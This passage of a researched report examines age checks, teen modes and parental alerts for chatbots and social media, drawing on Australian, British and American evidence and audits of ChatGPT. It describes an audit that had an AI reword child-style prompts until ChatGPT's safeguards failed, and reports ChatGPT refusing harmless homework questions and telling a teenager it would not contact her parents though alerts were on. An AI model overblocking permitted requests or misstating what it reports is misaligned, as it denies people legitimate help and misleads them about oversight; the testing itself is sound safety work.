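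The test is therefore weak evidence about the share of teenagers whom OpenAI misses in the long run, but much better evidence that a teenager who opens an account with a false age can go at least a week without protection. The failure to act on an explicit "I am 13" is the more serious finding, because the software did not have to guess the user's age from habits. Some adults do type such things as a joke or for a story, and automatically moving accounts to the teen experience would affect them too. But OpenAI had promised to choose the safer experience when in doubt, and a user's statement that they are 13 should create some doubt.

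The institute also warns that age-aware replies may mislead families. A parent who sees ChatGPT address a child as a 13-year-old may conclude that the teen mode is on. Parents can check this reliably in the account settings, which show whether OpenAI is treating the user as under 18. A teenager mistaken for an adult can also receive ads, which OpenAI does not show in the teen mode, and the settings for personalised ads are on by default.

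### Age signals from phones and app stores

A phone or an app store can also pass an age signal to a chatbot app. The signal is based on the age somebody entered when setting up the device, and the app receives a range, such as 13 to 15, rather than a date of birth. Some governments now want companies to use such signals.

An age signal from the device requires less data than any other method except self-declaration, because the user proves an age once, if at all, and each app learns very little. Its accuracy depends on who entered the age. A parent who sets up a 12-year-old's first phone will usually enter the right age. A 15-year-old who sets up a second-hand phone alone is again self-declaring an age, this time to the phone's maker. The signal also misses a teenager who uses ChatGPT in the browser of a school laptop or on a parent's tablet.

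Several companies in the Australian trial combined device signals with face estimates, identity documents or information from mobile phone networks. There seems to be no public test of the device signals' accuracy. NIST's evaluation and the trial's work on face estimation can't establish it, because a face check's errors have nothing to do with who typed an age into a phone.

### What the errors mean across a million accounts

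Error rates can mislead unless one also knows what share of users are minors. Suppose a service has one million accounts, minors own 10% of them, and the age check mistakes 12% of the minors for adults and 10% of the adults for minors. The 10% share of minors is roughly right for ChatGPT, which has over a billion weekly users, about 100 million of them under 18. The 12% comes from the press reports, and the 10% error rate for adults is a guess.

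| | Accounts | Treated as minors | Treated as adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 100,000 | 88,000 | 12,000 |
| Adults | 900,000 | 90,000 | 810,000 |

The check misses 12,000 minors and puts 90,000 adults in the teen mode. Only 88,000 of the 178,000 people in that mode, or about half, are minors. Most of the mistakes involve adults because they far outnumber minors, and alerts about rare crises have the same problem.

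The result depends heavily on the inputs. If the check misjudged 5% of adults, two-thirds of the people in the teen mode would be minors. If it misjudged 10% but half of the minors had already given their real age, it would have to find the other 50,000 minors among 950,000 accounts that claim to be adults. It would find 44,000 of them and misjudge the same 90,000 adults, so only one in three of the accounts it moved to the teen mode would belong to a minor.

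A company can also make its check stricter. Suppose a stricter setting halved the number of missed minors to 6,000 but doubled the number of misjudged adults to 180,000. For each extra minor placed in the teen mode, 15 extra adults would be restricted too. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the teen mode helps minors and how much trouble it causes adults.

### Privacy, exclusion and appeals

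Every check that is better than self-declaration requires more information about users, including adults, and document checks require the most. Persona deletes the document or selfie within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. That is a reasonable design, but it relies on Persona to keep its promise and to secure the many identity documents it receives. The Australian trial's preliminary findings included "concerning evidence" that some providers sought too much personal information, according to Guardian Australia's *Trial reveals flaws in tech intended to enforce Australian social media ban*.

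A face check can intrude less on privacy, because the software can delete the photo within seconds and sometimes runs entirely on the user's phone. Two of the companies in the Australian trial worked that way.

Age prediction draws on what all users, including adults, talk about and when they are awake, although it feels less intrusive because nobody has to submit anything. Adults can ask OpenAI to stop predicting their age, but to make it stop they have to verify with Persona, if their account offers the option, by submitting a document or a selfie. Otherwise the software keeps analysing their habits.

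Some adults can't easily prove their age. They may have no current ID, have one in a former name, or be afraid to link their identity to conversations about an abusive partner or an illness. Average figures understate how much an age check burdens these people.

The reply to these worries is that putting an adult in the teen mode is a mild mistake. The adult keeps the account and can still write, study and ask questions, but mainly loses access to graphic violence, sexual or romantic role-play, dangerous challenges and content that promotes extreme dieting. An adult who objects can appeal in a few minutes, whereas a missed minor may go without protection for months. On this view, a company should be willing to misclassify many adults for each minor it finds.

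The stricter setting in the last example restricted 90,000 more adults to reach 6,000 more minors. If 1% of those minors have a serious crisis in a year, again an illustrative figure, that is 60 teenagers. If every extra adult spends five minutes on an appeal, the total is 7,500 hours, or 125 hours for each teenager in crisis. Most people would accept that burden if the teen mode made a real difference in a crisis, but it would be unjustified if the teen mode did nothing.

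The calculation depends on the appeal being easy, and it may not be for the adults who most need it. Age prediction probably misjudges mostly young adults, since a 19-year-old student keeps similar hours and asks about similar homework to a 17-year-old. Selfie checks also work worst for young adults. With errors of 3 years, a selfie would clear only about 2% of 19-year-olds if the cut-off were 25, and about a quarter if it were 21. The rest would need a document. A lower cut-off would clear more of them, but also more 17-year-olds who appeal. OpenAI's help page doesn't give the cut-off that Persona uses.

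On balance, the argument for putting users of uncertain age in teen mode is good, provided that adults can appeal with evidence other than a face scan and that the company publishes how many appeal and how many succeed. The argument is much weaker where being judged a minor means exclusion. Character.AI bans under-18s from open-ended chats, so an adult mistaken for a minor loses the main feature and has no milder version to use during an appeal.

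## What teenagers did when age limits took effect

Teenagers who are about to lose an account have a reason to fool an age check, unlike volunteers in an accuracy test. Recent laws provide natural experiments in how teenagers respond, because each limit takes effect on a known date. Researchers compare behaviour before and after that date, or compare the people the law covers with people it doesn't. Teenagers can comply, get round the limit or move to another service. If the company never enforces the limit, they can carry on as before.

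### Australia's under-16 rule

On 10 December 2025 Australia began requiring ten platforms, including YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat and Instagram, to take "reasonable steps" to stop under-16s from holding accounts. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to A$49.5 million, while children and parents face no penalty. Each company chooses its own age checks. The rule covers only accounts, so a child can still watch videos without logging in.

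The first results were counts of accounts. *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a compliance report from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, states that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December and blocked more than 300,000 others by early March. One child may have had several of these accounts, and some were inactive, so the totals show that the companies acted but not how many children left.

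eSafety also surveyed 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15 in January and February. Just under half (49.7%) said their child had had an account before the rule, and 31.3% said their child still had one. A better survey questioned the children themselves. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares the answers of 803 children aged 10 to 15 in November and December 2025 with the same children's answers in March and April 2026. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, and the share who had used one in the past four weeks, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%.

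Parents reported that the share of children with accounts fell by 18 percentage points, while children reported a fall of 10. The parents' survey included younger children and relied on memory, which may explain part of the gap. Parents may also have known less than they thought. Among children who had used social media in the past four weeks, the share whose parents were unaware of it rose from 23.3% before the rule to 33.3% after it. Surveys of parents therefore tend to overstate how well an age limit works.

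The second survey followed individual children, so it also shows what those who lost their accounts did next:

| Before the rule | Three months after | Share of all children |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account | Still had one | 37% |
| Had an account | Used a platform without one | 10% |
| Had an account | Did not use any restricted platform | 3% |
| Used a platform without an account | Same | 20% |
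| Did not use any restricted platform | Same | 7% |
| Had no account | Had one | 5% |

About seven in ten children who had an account before the rule still had one, and a quarter had lost every account. The rest changed in some other way or gave unclear answers. Most of those who lost every account kept using the platforms without logging in, and only about 6% of the original account holders had stopped altogether.

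The survey had no control group, and the children were four months older the second time. Social media use normally rises with age, so the rule may have reduced use by a little more than the raw difference between the surveys. The share of children using social media at least daily stayed at about three in five.

Commercial polls taken later in the year also found that most children were still online. *Majority of teens still using social media despite Federal Government ban* (Greenhalgh) reports that 85% of 1,500 Australians aged 13 to 15 were using social media daily five months after the rule began. AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) reports that 78% of under-16s were still using the platforms in June. Neither poll gives a figure from before the rule, so they can't show whether use changed. eSafety scheduled its own one-year survey for November and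 December 2026.

### How children kept their accounts

Children who still had accounts could give more than one reason for still having them. The last column below converts their answers into rough shares of all children aged 10 to 15.

| Reason for still having an account | Share of account holders | Share of all children |
|---|---|---|
| The platform had not asked for proof of age | 50.2% | 21% |
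| The account listed an age of 16 or over | 37.1% | 16% |
| The age check wrongly judged the child old enough | 18.2% | 8% |
| The child got round the check by some other trick | 12.0% | 5% |
| A parent helped | 10.9% | 5% |
| The child opened a new account after losing one | 8.5% | 4% |
| The child used a VPN | 7.4% | 3% |

Few of these children had used a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user appear to be in another country. This is probably because half of them had never had to prove their age. A false age is not always a response to the rule, since some children will have entered it years earlier to meet a platform's minimum age of 13.

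The companies made some of the age checks easy to beat. eSafety found that some platforms invited children who had already said they were under 16 to try an age check anyway, and some let a child repeat the same check until the result was 16 or over. In the June poll that AdNews reported, only 31% of children had ever encountered a face scan, and close to half of those had passed as over 16. In March the regulator was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube for possible breaches.

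An independent study found similar rates of circumvention. In *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) surveyed 436 adolescents aged 12 to 16 just before the rule began, and 408 of them again about three months later. Depending on age group, 15% to 19% of under-16s had used a fake account, 9% to 29% had used somebody else's account, and only 2% to 3% had used a VPN or similar service. More than 85% of under-16s were still using restricted platforms.

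### Teenagers just under and just over 16

Barnes and colleagues also tried to measure the rule's effect by comparing teenagers just below and just above the age limit. A teenager aged 15 years and 10 months is much like one aged 16 years and 2 months, except that the rule covers only the younger one. If social media use jumps sharply at the 16th birthday, the rule probably caused the jump. This method, called regression discontinuity, avoids the problem of worried parents setting more rules, because the age limit applies however worried a teenager's parents are.

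The researchers found no clear jump in daily use around the 16th birthday. The estimated gap was about 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 92 points in one direction to 83 in the other, which includes almost any possible effect. The estimate used only the 87 teenagers closest to their 16th birthday, and the researchers had planned the study to detect a very large effect, such as a gap between 90% and 45%.

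The simple before-and-after figures are more encouraging. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over. If daily use in the younger group would otherwise have risen as much as in the older group, the rule cut it by about 18 points. But the older group had only 100 members, and there is no evidence that use in the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Daily use among 12- and 13-year-olds fell only slightly, from 51% to 49%.

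The method also measures the rule's effect at the age where it was likely to work worst. Age checks are least likely to catch a 15-year-old who is a few weeks short of 16, and many of that teenager's friends are legally online. Even a much larger study of this kind would therefore provide little evidence about whether the rule protected 12-year-olds.

The Age Verification Providers Association, which represents firms that sell age checks, drew a different conclusion from the results. *BMJ publishes research confirming age assurance is not being deployed in Australia* argues that companies barely switched the checks on, so nobody has yet tested the rule. eSafety's figures largely support its argument. In an editorial published with the study, Amrit Kaur Purba also distinguished a policy's effectiveness from how well companies had put it into practice, according to the BMJ Group. The Australian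 evidence shows how little an age limit achieves when companies enforce it weakly, but it can't show what strict enforcement would do.

### Where the time went

Use of other platforms rose modestly, as would be expected if children had left the restricted ones for them. In eSafety's survey of children, use of Pinterest, which the regulator had not put on its list of restricted platforms, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%, and use of the photo app BeReal rose from 0.2% to 2.2%. Reddit use also rose, from 6.1% to 9.4%, although the rule covers Reddit. The share of children who messaged people at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%. The regulator cautions that some of these changes may be ordinary fluctuations.

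Download figures suggest that children tried obscure apps mostly out of curiosity. Several alternative apps rose in the download rankings around 10 December and then dropped back, according to eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age Compliance Update* (2026), a briefing for the responsible minister. Bluesky, a rival to X, had 1,571 downloads in the first week of December and 136 in the last two weeks. These figures cover users of all ages, and Bluesky had announced that it would also apply the rule.

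Teenagers do not seem to have replaced social media with chatbots. eSafety's survey found no significant change in how often children used AI chatbots, assistants or companions. When Barnes and colleagues asked adolescents about AI companions, 23% to 40%, depending on age, thought they were spending less time with them since the rule began, and 8% to 12% thought they were spending more. These recollections are unreliable, and most teenagers were still on social media, so they had little extra time to spend on chatbots. Stricter enforcement might give a different result.

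### Pornography sites in Britain and the United States

Age checks seem to have worked in Britain. Since 25 July 2025, the Online Safety Act has required services that allow pornography, or content promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, to use effective age checks to keep children away from it. Barnes and colleagues contrast their own results with research showing that access to pornography sites in Britain fell by 30% to 50% after the checks began. The British law does not accept a typed-in age, which was the most common check that the Australian adolescents reported.

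The fall in the British figures does not measure how many children stopped seeing pornography. Most visitors to these sites are adults, and some of them will have left because they did not want to show a pornography site their face or a document. Visitors who use a VPN may also be missing from the British figures even though they still visit. To measure children's exposure, researchers would have to ask children, as Przybylski and Nash did for home filters, but do so both before and after the checks began.

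The most quoted British statistic is the surge in VPN subscriptions, which Barnes and colleagues put at more than 1,000% in some cases. Such figures come mostly from companies that sell VPNs. They don't show who signed up, and because the starting number is undisclosed, a 1,000% rise could mean an increase from 100 sign-ups a day to 1,100. Ofcom, which enforces the law, found that the number of daily VPN app users, including adults, more than doubled that summer and had fallen considerably by November. The Australian surveys are better evidence about teenagers because they asked minors directly, but few children in Australia needed a VPN.

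US states passed age verification laws for pornography sites at different times, which gives researchers more to compare. Louisiana's law took effect in January 2023, and 25 states had such laws in force by January 2026, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). The largest sites responded in different ways, and some ignored the laws.

Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, used Google search data to estimate what the early laws did. For each state with a law, they combined states without one to match its earlier search pattern, then used the combination to estimate what would have happened without the law. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the main site that complied were 51% lower than this estimate, and searches for the main site that did not comply were 48.1% higher. The two percentages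 have different bases, so they don't cancel out, but they show that many people looked for a site that would not ask their age.

The Phoenix Center (2025), an American think tank, found that searches for VPNs stayed high for about 20 weeks after an age-limit law took effect, while searches for free pornography showed no sign of falling back. It suggested that the laws might obstruct adults more than minors, because minors are especially good at using VPNs. The search data can't support that claim because they don't include the searcher's age. Some people who search for VPNs also never install one.

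Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, tracked the browsing of individual people. For every 100 hours that people had spent on the top adult sites before the restrictions:

- about 50 were on sites that ignored the laws, and carried on as before;
- 30 continued on the restricted sites through VPNs;
- 10 moved from sites that complied to sites that did not;
- 10 stopped.

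Total time fell by only about 10%, because the laws affected only the half spent on sites that complied. Of that half, 60% continued through circumvention, 20% moved elsewhere and 20% ended. The result is mostly about adults, who have more money for a VPN than a 13-year-old and may be less worried about being caught. But it shows two separate weaknesses in the laws, noncompliance by sites and circumvention by users.

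The American and Australian figures on VPNs differ so much partly because the American one counts hours (30 in 100) and the Australian one counts children (3 in 100). Heavy users account for many hours and may be the quickest to get a VPN, which would raise the American figure. The age checks also differed. American visitors who refused to prove their age were blocked, and could get around the block with a VPN that made them appear to be in another state, whereas Australian children usually faced no check at all. If Australia's platforms enforced the rule as strictly as the complying American sites, VPN use among its teenagers would probably rise well above 3%.

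### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat

Character.AI's restriction on minors is the closest precedent for chatbots, and the least studied. On 29 October 2025 the company announced that under-18s would lose open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November. Until then it limited their chats, initially to two hours a day, and planned to lower the limit in steps. Teenagers could keep their accounts and use other features, such as making videos and stories with the characters. To identify minors, the company combined its own age-prediction software with checks by outside firms, including Persona, which also handles appeals for ChatGPT.

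A gradual reduction is a sensible way to end a habit, especially when some users have become attached to a character. Some teenagers still described grief in online posts and press interviews. Like app-store reviews of monitoring apps, those accounts help explain why some teenagers were upset but not how many were. Others may have been relieved. Teachers told eSafety that some Australian pupils seemed relieved when they lost access to social media.

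Nobody seems to have published a study of where teenagers went after Character.AI's age limit took effect. The company knows how many accounts it restricted, how many of their owners appealed, and how many new adult accounts appeared in the following weeks, so it could have estimated how many teenagers got around the limit. Finding out where the others went would have required a survey of its teenage users before and after 25 November.

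Barnes and colleagues found that more adolescents reported a decrease in time spent with AI companions than an increase. Character.AI's ban on minors may partly explain this. The ban took effect about two weeks before Australia's rule began, so an Australian 14-year-old asked in March about changes since December could easily have had both events in mind. This is speculation, because the researchers did not ask which companions the adolescents had used.

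### Whether some friction is better than none

Defenders of age limits accept that many teenagers will get around them. When the eSafety results came out in July, the Australian government compared the rule to minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). Teenagers still drink, but the laws make alcohol harder to get. On this argument, a limit can protect younger children, who are less able to evade it, and teenagers who don't care enough to try.

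The Australian data don't yet show that younger children benefit most. Use of restricted platforms fell from 92.4% to 87.8% among 13- to 15-year-olds and from 78.9% to 74.8% among 10- to 12-year-olds. Both falls are about 5% of the starting figure, and only the older group's was statistically significant. In the study by Barnes and colleagues, 12- and 13-year-olds also changed less than 14- and 15-year-olds. But this is a weak test of whether younger children benefit most, because so few children faced a real check.

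The age limits seem to have affected less determined children. eSafety found that about one child in eight had lost every account, and that 36.3% of parents whose child had lost an account said the child had closed it. Without an account, a child can still watch videos but cannot receive private messages from strangers or post publicly under their own name, and ending those may matter more than preventing an hour of videos.

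The rule also changed what families regard as normal. The share of children who thought most people their age used social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and parents of 10- to 12-year-olds felt less pressure to allow what other parents allow. One parent in the eSafety survey welcomed support for limits the family already had. Another said their 14-year-old left Snapchat when the law began and enjoyed being without it, but later went back because friends were still there.

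Age limits that only partly keep children off social media can also leave parents less aware of their children's use. The fall in parents' awareness was statistically significant only among parents of girls and parents of 10- to 12-year-olds. Among girls who used social media, the share with an unaware parent rose from 20.2% to 33.2%. A child who believes that an account is against the rules has a reason to hide it, even though the law doesn't punish children, and may be slower to tell anyone if something goes wrong. Parents of younger children also reported fewer arguments about social media, which might be a real improvement or might mean that parents knew less about what their children were doing.

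Even an age limit that works may improve health only slightly. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* that reviews have found only small associations between social media use and adolescents' mental health. There is too little evidence on chatbots to show whether their effect is larger, but a chatbot limit that worked only some of the time could still prevent a few serious crises.

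### What carries over to chatbots

Switching services is easier with chatbots than with social media. A teenager who leaves Snapchat loses contact with friends unless those friends leave too, which is why the 14-year-old went back. Using a chatbot doesn't depend on friends using it, so a teenager shut out of one can get much the same homework help from another within a minute, usually for free. Companion characters are harder to replace, because the teenager loses a shared history with that character, but another company can offer something similar.

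The American experience suggests that coverage matters as much as the strength of any one check, because half of the browsing there took place on sites that ignored the laws. Broad coverage is easier to achieve with general chatbots. In the Common Sense Media survey, nearly two-thirds of young users had ChatGPT or a Google product as their main AI, so two companies could apply age checks to most of the market. The market for companion chatbots has more small companies, some of which may accept teenagers that larger ones turn away.

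Chatbots are also built into other products, including search engines, messaging apps and games. A limit on accounts with a chatbot company doesn't cover a chatbot in a messaging app, and teenagers may not think of that chatbot as a separate service. Lawmakers would have to define the features they want to restrict, such as romantic role-play or simulated friendship, instead of listing companies the way eSafety did for social media.

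Another gap is that people can use ChatGPT without an account. In Australia, 10% of children went from having an account to using a platform without one. A company could close most of this gap by applying teen mode to everyone who isn't logged in, which would inconvenience adults only until they logged in. This would not restore parental controls, which need an account to link, or let the company notice danger building up over several visits.

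Some AI models can also be downloaded and run on a personal computer. No company then sees the conversation, so there is no age check, crisis referral or parental alert, and no service for a chatbot law to regulate. This currently takes more skill and better equipment than most teenagers have, and it is probably rare among them. But it limits what any age check can achieve, because the teenagers most determined to avoid supervision will always be able to use these models instead.

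The only sudden block on a chatbot for a whole country came in spring 2023, when Italy's data protection authority objected to ChatGPT and OpenAI made it unavailable there for about a month. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) compares Italian searches for VPNs and use of the anonymity network Tor with those in other European Union countries. It reports that attempts to get round the block increased quickly. The users were probably mostly adults, and ChatGPT had few rivals then, whereas today an Italian could open another chatbot.

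A ban and a teen mode also give teenagers different reasons to evade. A teenager who wants help with algebra loses almost nothing in a teen mode and has little reason to claim to be 18. One who wants a romantic character, or wants to talk about suicide without a parent finding out, loses access to that and has more reason to lie. Evasion will therefore be most common among the teenagers the protection is most meant for. If 80% of all teenagers stayed in the teen mode, the share among this group could be much lower.

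Those who evade also lose whatever protection the service offers to minors. A simple calculation shows when a ban is still worthwhile. Suppose that unprotected use carries a certain risk, that a teen mode reduces it by some share e, and that a ban makes some share s of teenagers stop using chatbots of that kind, while the others carry on unprotected, either as supposed adults or on another service. For N teenagers who each face a risk r without protection:

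risk with a teen mode = N × r × (1 − e)

risk with a ban = N × r × (1 − s)

The ban is safer only if the share of teenagers it stops (s) is larger than the share of harm the teen mode prevents (e). The natural experiments give rough values for s. About 6% of Australian children with accounts stopped using the restricted platforms, and about 20% of the affected hours ended in the American states. Access fell by 30% to 50% in Britain, but that probably overstates how many people stopped. If a chatbot ban did as well as the American laws, a teen mode that prevented more than a fifth of the harm would be safer.

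The formula favors the teen mode because it assumes that nobody evades it. It also assumes that every teenager faces the same risk. If 30% evaded the teen mode, and it prevented half of the harm for the other 70%, it would prevent 35% overall. That would still be better than a ban that stopped 20%, but not one that stopped 50%. For romantic or sexual characters, where a safe version may be impossible, e could be close to zero, and even a ban that many teenagers evaded would be better than no ban.

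## Tests of chatbots using accounts registered to teenagers

Whether a teen mode is safer than a ban depends on how much harm the teen mode prevents, which nobody has measured directly. But two groups of researchers have tested which protections operate at all by opening ChatGPT accounts for invented teenagers and staging risky conversations.

### How the tests work

Testers register an account with a teenager's age and usually link it to a second account set up as the parent's. They send the chatbot a set of prewritten messages, score each reply, for instance on whether the chatbot refused a harmful request or named a crisis hotline, and check the parent's inbox for alerts. Because the messages are fixed, testers can send them again after the company changes the product and compare the replies.

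A script of fixed messages doesn't react to what the chatbot writes, so some testers instead play a character with a backstory and a rough plan for how the conversation will deepen. This is closer to how a troubled teenager might talk, but harder to repeat exactly. The chatbot's replies also vary between attempts, so a percentage across 200 prompts is much better evidence than a single exchange, however shocking.

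Good tests include harmless questions too, because a chatbot that refused everything would pass any test made up only of dangerous ones.

### An audit of ChatGPT's first parental controls

Ersoz and colleagues, at the University of Texas at Austin, published their audit in January 2026, seven months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens. They tested seven areas of risk: physical harm, pornography, privacy violations, health advice, fraud, hate speech and malware.

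An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote opening messages for each area and age band in the style of a child. The researchers' software sent each message to ChatGPT's underlying model and scored the reply. It then reworded the message and tried again until it got an unsuitable reply or had failed 15 times. The rewording might change the tone or add a cover story, such as homework. People then typed the resulting messages into the ChatGPT website from a child's account with parental controls on, and the researchers monitored the linked parent's email.

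They recorded four measures:

- how often a session produced a parental alert;
- how often ChatGPT gave a reply unsuitable for a child;
- how often it refused a harmless educational question, which is overblocking;
- how often it showed a visible warning or offered a safer version of the answer.

The parent received no alerts about privacy, fraud, hate speech or malware. Alerts about physical harm, pornography and some health questions came only intermittently, and physical harm produced the most.

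The lack of alerts in four areas is probably a matter of policy rather than a malfunction. According to OpenAI's help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, the company may alert parents to serious self-harm, behaviour associated with disordered eating, and conversations about violence that lead it to act against the account. Fraud and malware aren't on the list. Parents may still expect to hear about them, as many of those whom Driscoll and colleagues interviewed did.

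The intermittent alerts about physical harm are harder to interpret. The software may have missed real danger, or it may have correctly ignored messages presented as homework or fiction. OpenAI stated in July 2026 that its newer alerts about violence were not meant to cover fictional writing, gaming or abstract questions. It is unclear why the software sent alerts about pornography, since the help page doesn't mention the subject.

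ChatGPT often overblocked, refusing harmless questions about anatomy homework, historical texts that quoted slurs, and how to avoid being hacked. It did this most when a question contained a word associated with a risky topic. Parents were not notified of these refusals. Ersoz and colleagues suggest sending parents summaries of them, but a summary would reveal what the teenager had asked about, and the same objection applies to Meta's topic lists.

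Unsuitable replies were rare by comparison. They appeared mainly in health advice and in sexual content that avoided explicit words. ChatGPT's current model produced fewer of them than the older GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, so it seems to have handled dangerous requests more safely while still refusing too many harmless ones.

These results show a pattern, but they don't show what an average family would experience. Claude wrote the opening messages, and no specialist in child development checked whether they sounded like a child's. The rewording process also looked for messages that got past the safeguards, so the test was harder on the safeguards than ordinary use would be. Another AI model, ChatGPT 5, judged the replies, and it may miss the same problems as the product it was judging. People reviewed every reply that it marked as unsuitable but only a tenth of those it passed, so some bad replies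 probably went uncounted.

### Alerts on new and established accounts

The Youth AI Safety Institute published a much larger test on 7 October 2026. Its staff had already been testing ChatGPT with teenage accounts that summer, so they could repeat the same prompts on the same kinds of account after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens. The first round ran from 13 July to 17 August and the second from 25 August to 28 September, with roughly 2,000 prompts in each.

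To find out what triggers an alert, the institute's testers created more than a dozen free accounts and linked each to a parent. They played four characters: a 14-year-old with suicidal thoughts, a 13-year-old who self-harmed, and a 16-year-old and a 17-year-old with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. All of them included explicit disclosures, but none produced an alert.

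Testers also monitored a linked parent's inbox while they ran a broad set of mental health prompts over several weeks. Child and adolescent psychiatrists judged which of those prompts warranted a crisis resource, such as a hotline, and the institute counted them.

| Accounts | Conversations | Alerts to the parent |
|---|---|---|
| More than a dozen new accounts | One crisis conversation each, lasting up to an hour | None |
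| One 13-year-old's account, before the launch | 990 prompts, 541 warranting a crisis resource | Two, arriving three hours and three days after the first crisis message |
| One 13-year-old's account, after the launch | 450 prompts, 251 warranting a crisis resource | Two, each within an hour |

News coverage, including Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), led with the figure in the last row. That figure makes the alerts on that account look worse than they were. Almost half of the 450 prompts didn't warrant a crisis resource, and many others concerned conditions such as psychosis that OpenAI's alerts don't cover. The alerts cover suicide, self-harm and disordered eating, and the parent promptly received one message about suicide or self-harm and one about disordered eating.

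OpenAI sent no further alerts while the testers kept discussing the same subjects. A parent who has just heard that a child may be suicidal doesn't need many more emails that evening, but should probably be told if the danger remains two weeks later. The alerts also didn't give the time of the conversation. Adding it would reduce the teenager's privacy only slightly and would help a parent judge how urgently to act.

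The institute concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history of sensitive conversations than on how serious a message is. If so, a teenager who had used ChatGPT only for homework for months and then disclosed a crisis for the first time might not trigger an alert. But the evidence for this is thin. The accounts that produced alerts had longer histories and had also been linked to a parent for longer, so either could be the reason. The alert about suicide or self-harm came from testing on 28 August, three days after the second round began, so that account had only a few days of history unless testers had used it earlier.

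A better test, which nobody has published, would link the accounts, use them for ordinary homework for two weeks, and only then simulate a crisis.

One of the four characters was a 14-year-old with an abusive father and no living mother, and the tester told ChatGPT that the girl would be in danger if it contacted her father. A human reviewer who read that might reasonably decide not to alert the linked parent. That could explain the missing alerts for her, but not for the other three characters.

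ChatGPT also told a tester with a linked account that it would not contact her parents, although alerts were switched on. A teenager who believed this and later learned that a parent had received an alert would have good reason to feel deceived. The case for narrow alerts depends on teenagers knowing in advance when their parents will be alerted, and here the chatbot misstated that.

### Crisis referrals before and after the launch

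A crisis referral reaches teenagers whether or not a parent has linked an account, so for most of them it matters more than the alerts. Before testing, three psychiatrists judged that 201 of the Youth AI Safety Institute's 390 mental health prompts warranted a crisis resource. Testers sent these prompts from linked accounts registered to 13-year-olds and recorded what each reply contained.

| The reply included | Before the launch | After the launch |
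|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The fall from 77% to 74% amounts to about six prompts out of 201. In a rough calculation that treats every prompt as independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large about half the time. Chance would produce the ten-point fall in hotlines only about one time in 40, and the rise in advice to involve a trusted adult is similarly hard to attribute to chance. So teen mode probably didn't change how often a teenager got some kind of resource, but ChatGPT now sends them more often to a parent or teacher and less often to a hotline.

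Whether that is worse depends on the topic, and the topics moved in opposite directions:

| Topic | Replies naming a hotline, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Mood problems | 44% | 0% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |

Nearly a quarter of replies to prompts about suicide and self-harm named no hotline, and 12% offered no resource of any kind, the same share as before the launch. These omissions are much harder to defend than leaving out a hotline when a teenager feels low, since a hotline isn't always the best answer then and it could be reasonable to suggest a parent or doctor instead.

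The institute requires a resource in at least 95% of replies for the harms it considers most severe. ChatGPT missed that standard on suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, and psychosis and mania. Under the institute's rules, one such failure is enough for an "unacceptable" rating, the worst, on keeping children safe. A chatbot could therefore get that rating without ever giving dangerous advice, so the individual figures are more informative than the verdict.

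Clinicians who reviewed the replies judged much of the advice sound, and some of it better than before the launch. In conversations about eating disorders, ChatGPT refused to help with extreme dieting or with hiding symptoms from a parent, recognised physical warning signs, and repeatedly urged the teenager to tell her mother and see a doctor. Its advice on friendships, coming out and puberty was generally suitable for the age group.

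But ChatGPT largely stopped asking questions after teen mode launched. Before, nearly every reply to the 201 prompts contained at least one question, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate physical danger. Afterwards, only 13% did. ChatGPT now usually has to guess how worrying an ambiguous message is, where a doctor or a teacher would ask.

The replies also became about half as long, which should help a frightened 13-year-old, but they were harder to read. Their average reading level, measured with a standard formula, rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade, partly because of clinical vocabulary. ChatGPT's replies did not differ noticeably between accounts registered to 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds, although the younger group would benefit most from simpler wording.

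Some failures looked like careless product design. When a tester described symptoms of psychosis and then claimed to have been joking, ChatGPT agreed to delete the disclosure from its memory, though it still suggested talking to an adult. During another crisis conversation, the app interrupted to ask which of two replies the user preferred. In a third conversation, about disordered eating, it asked for a rating on the App Store.

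ChatGPT also included a crisis resource in 27 of 30 replies to prompts about attention deficit disorder, though the psychiatrists thought none of the prompts warranted one. This problem is similar to overblocking but milder. A teenager who sees the same advice after every question about concentrating in class may stop reading it before they need it.

The institute acknowledges weaknesses in the comparison. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen settings may not be responsible for every difference. The institute also didn't calculate how often two people scoring the same reply would agree. That is a small problem for judging whether a reply names a hotline, and a bigger one for vaguer categories. All the accounts were in the San Francisco area, and testers didn't try voice mode, which some teenagers may prefer when they are upset.

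### Role-play and emotional dependence

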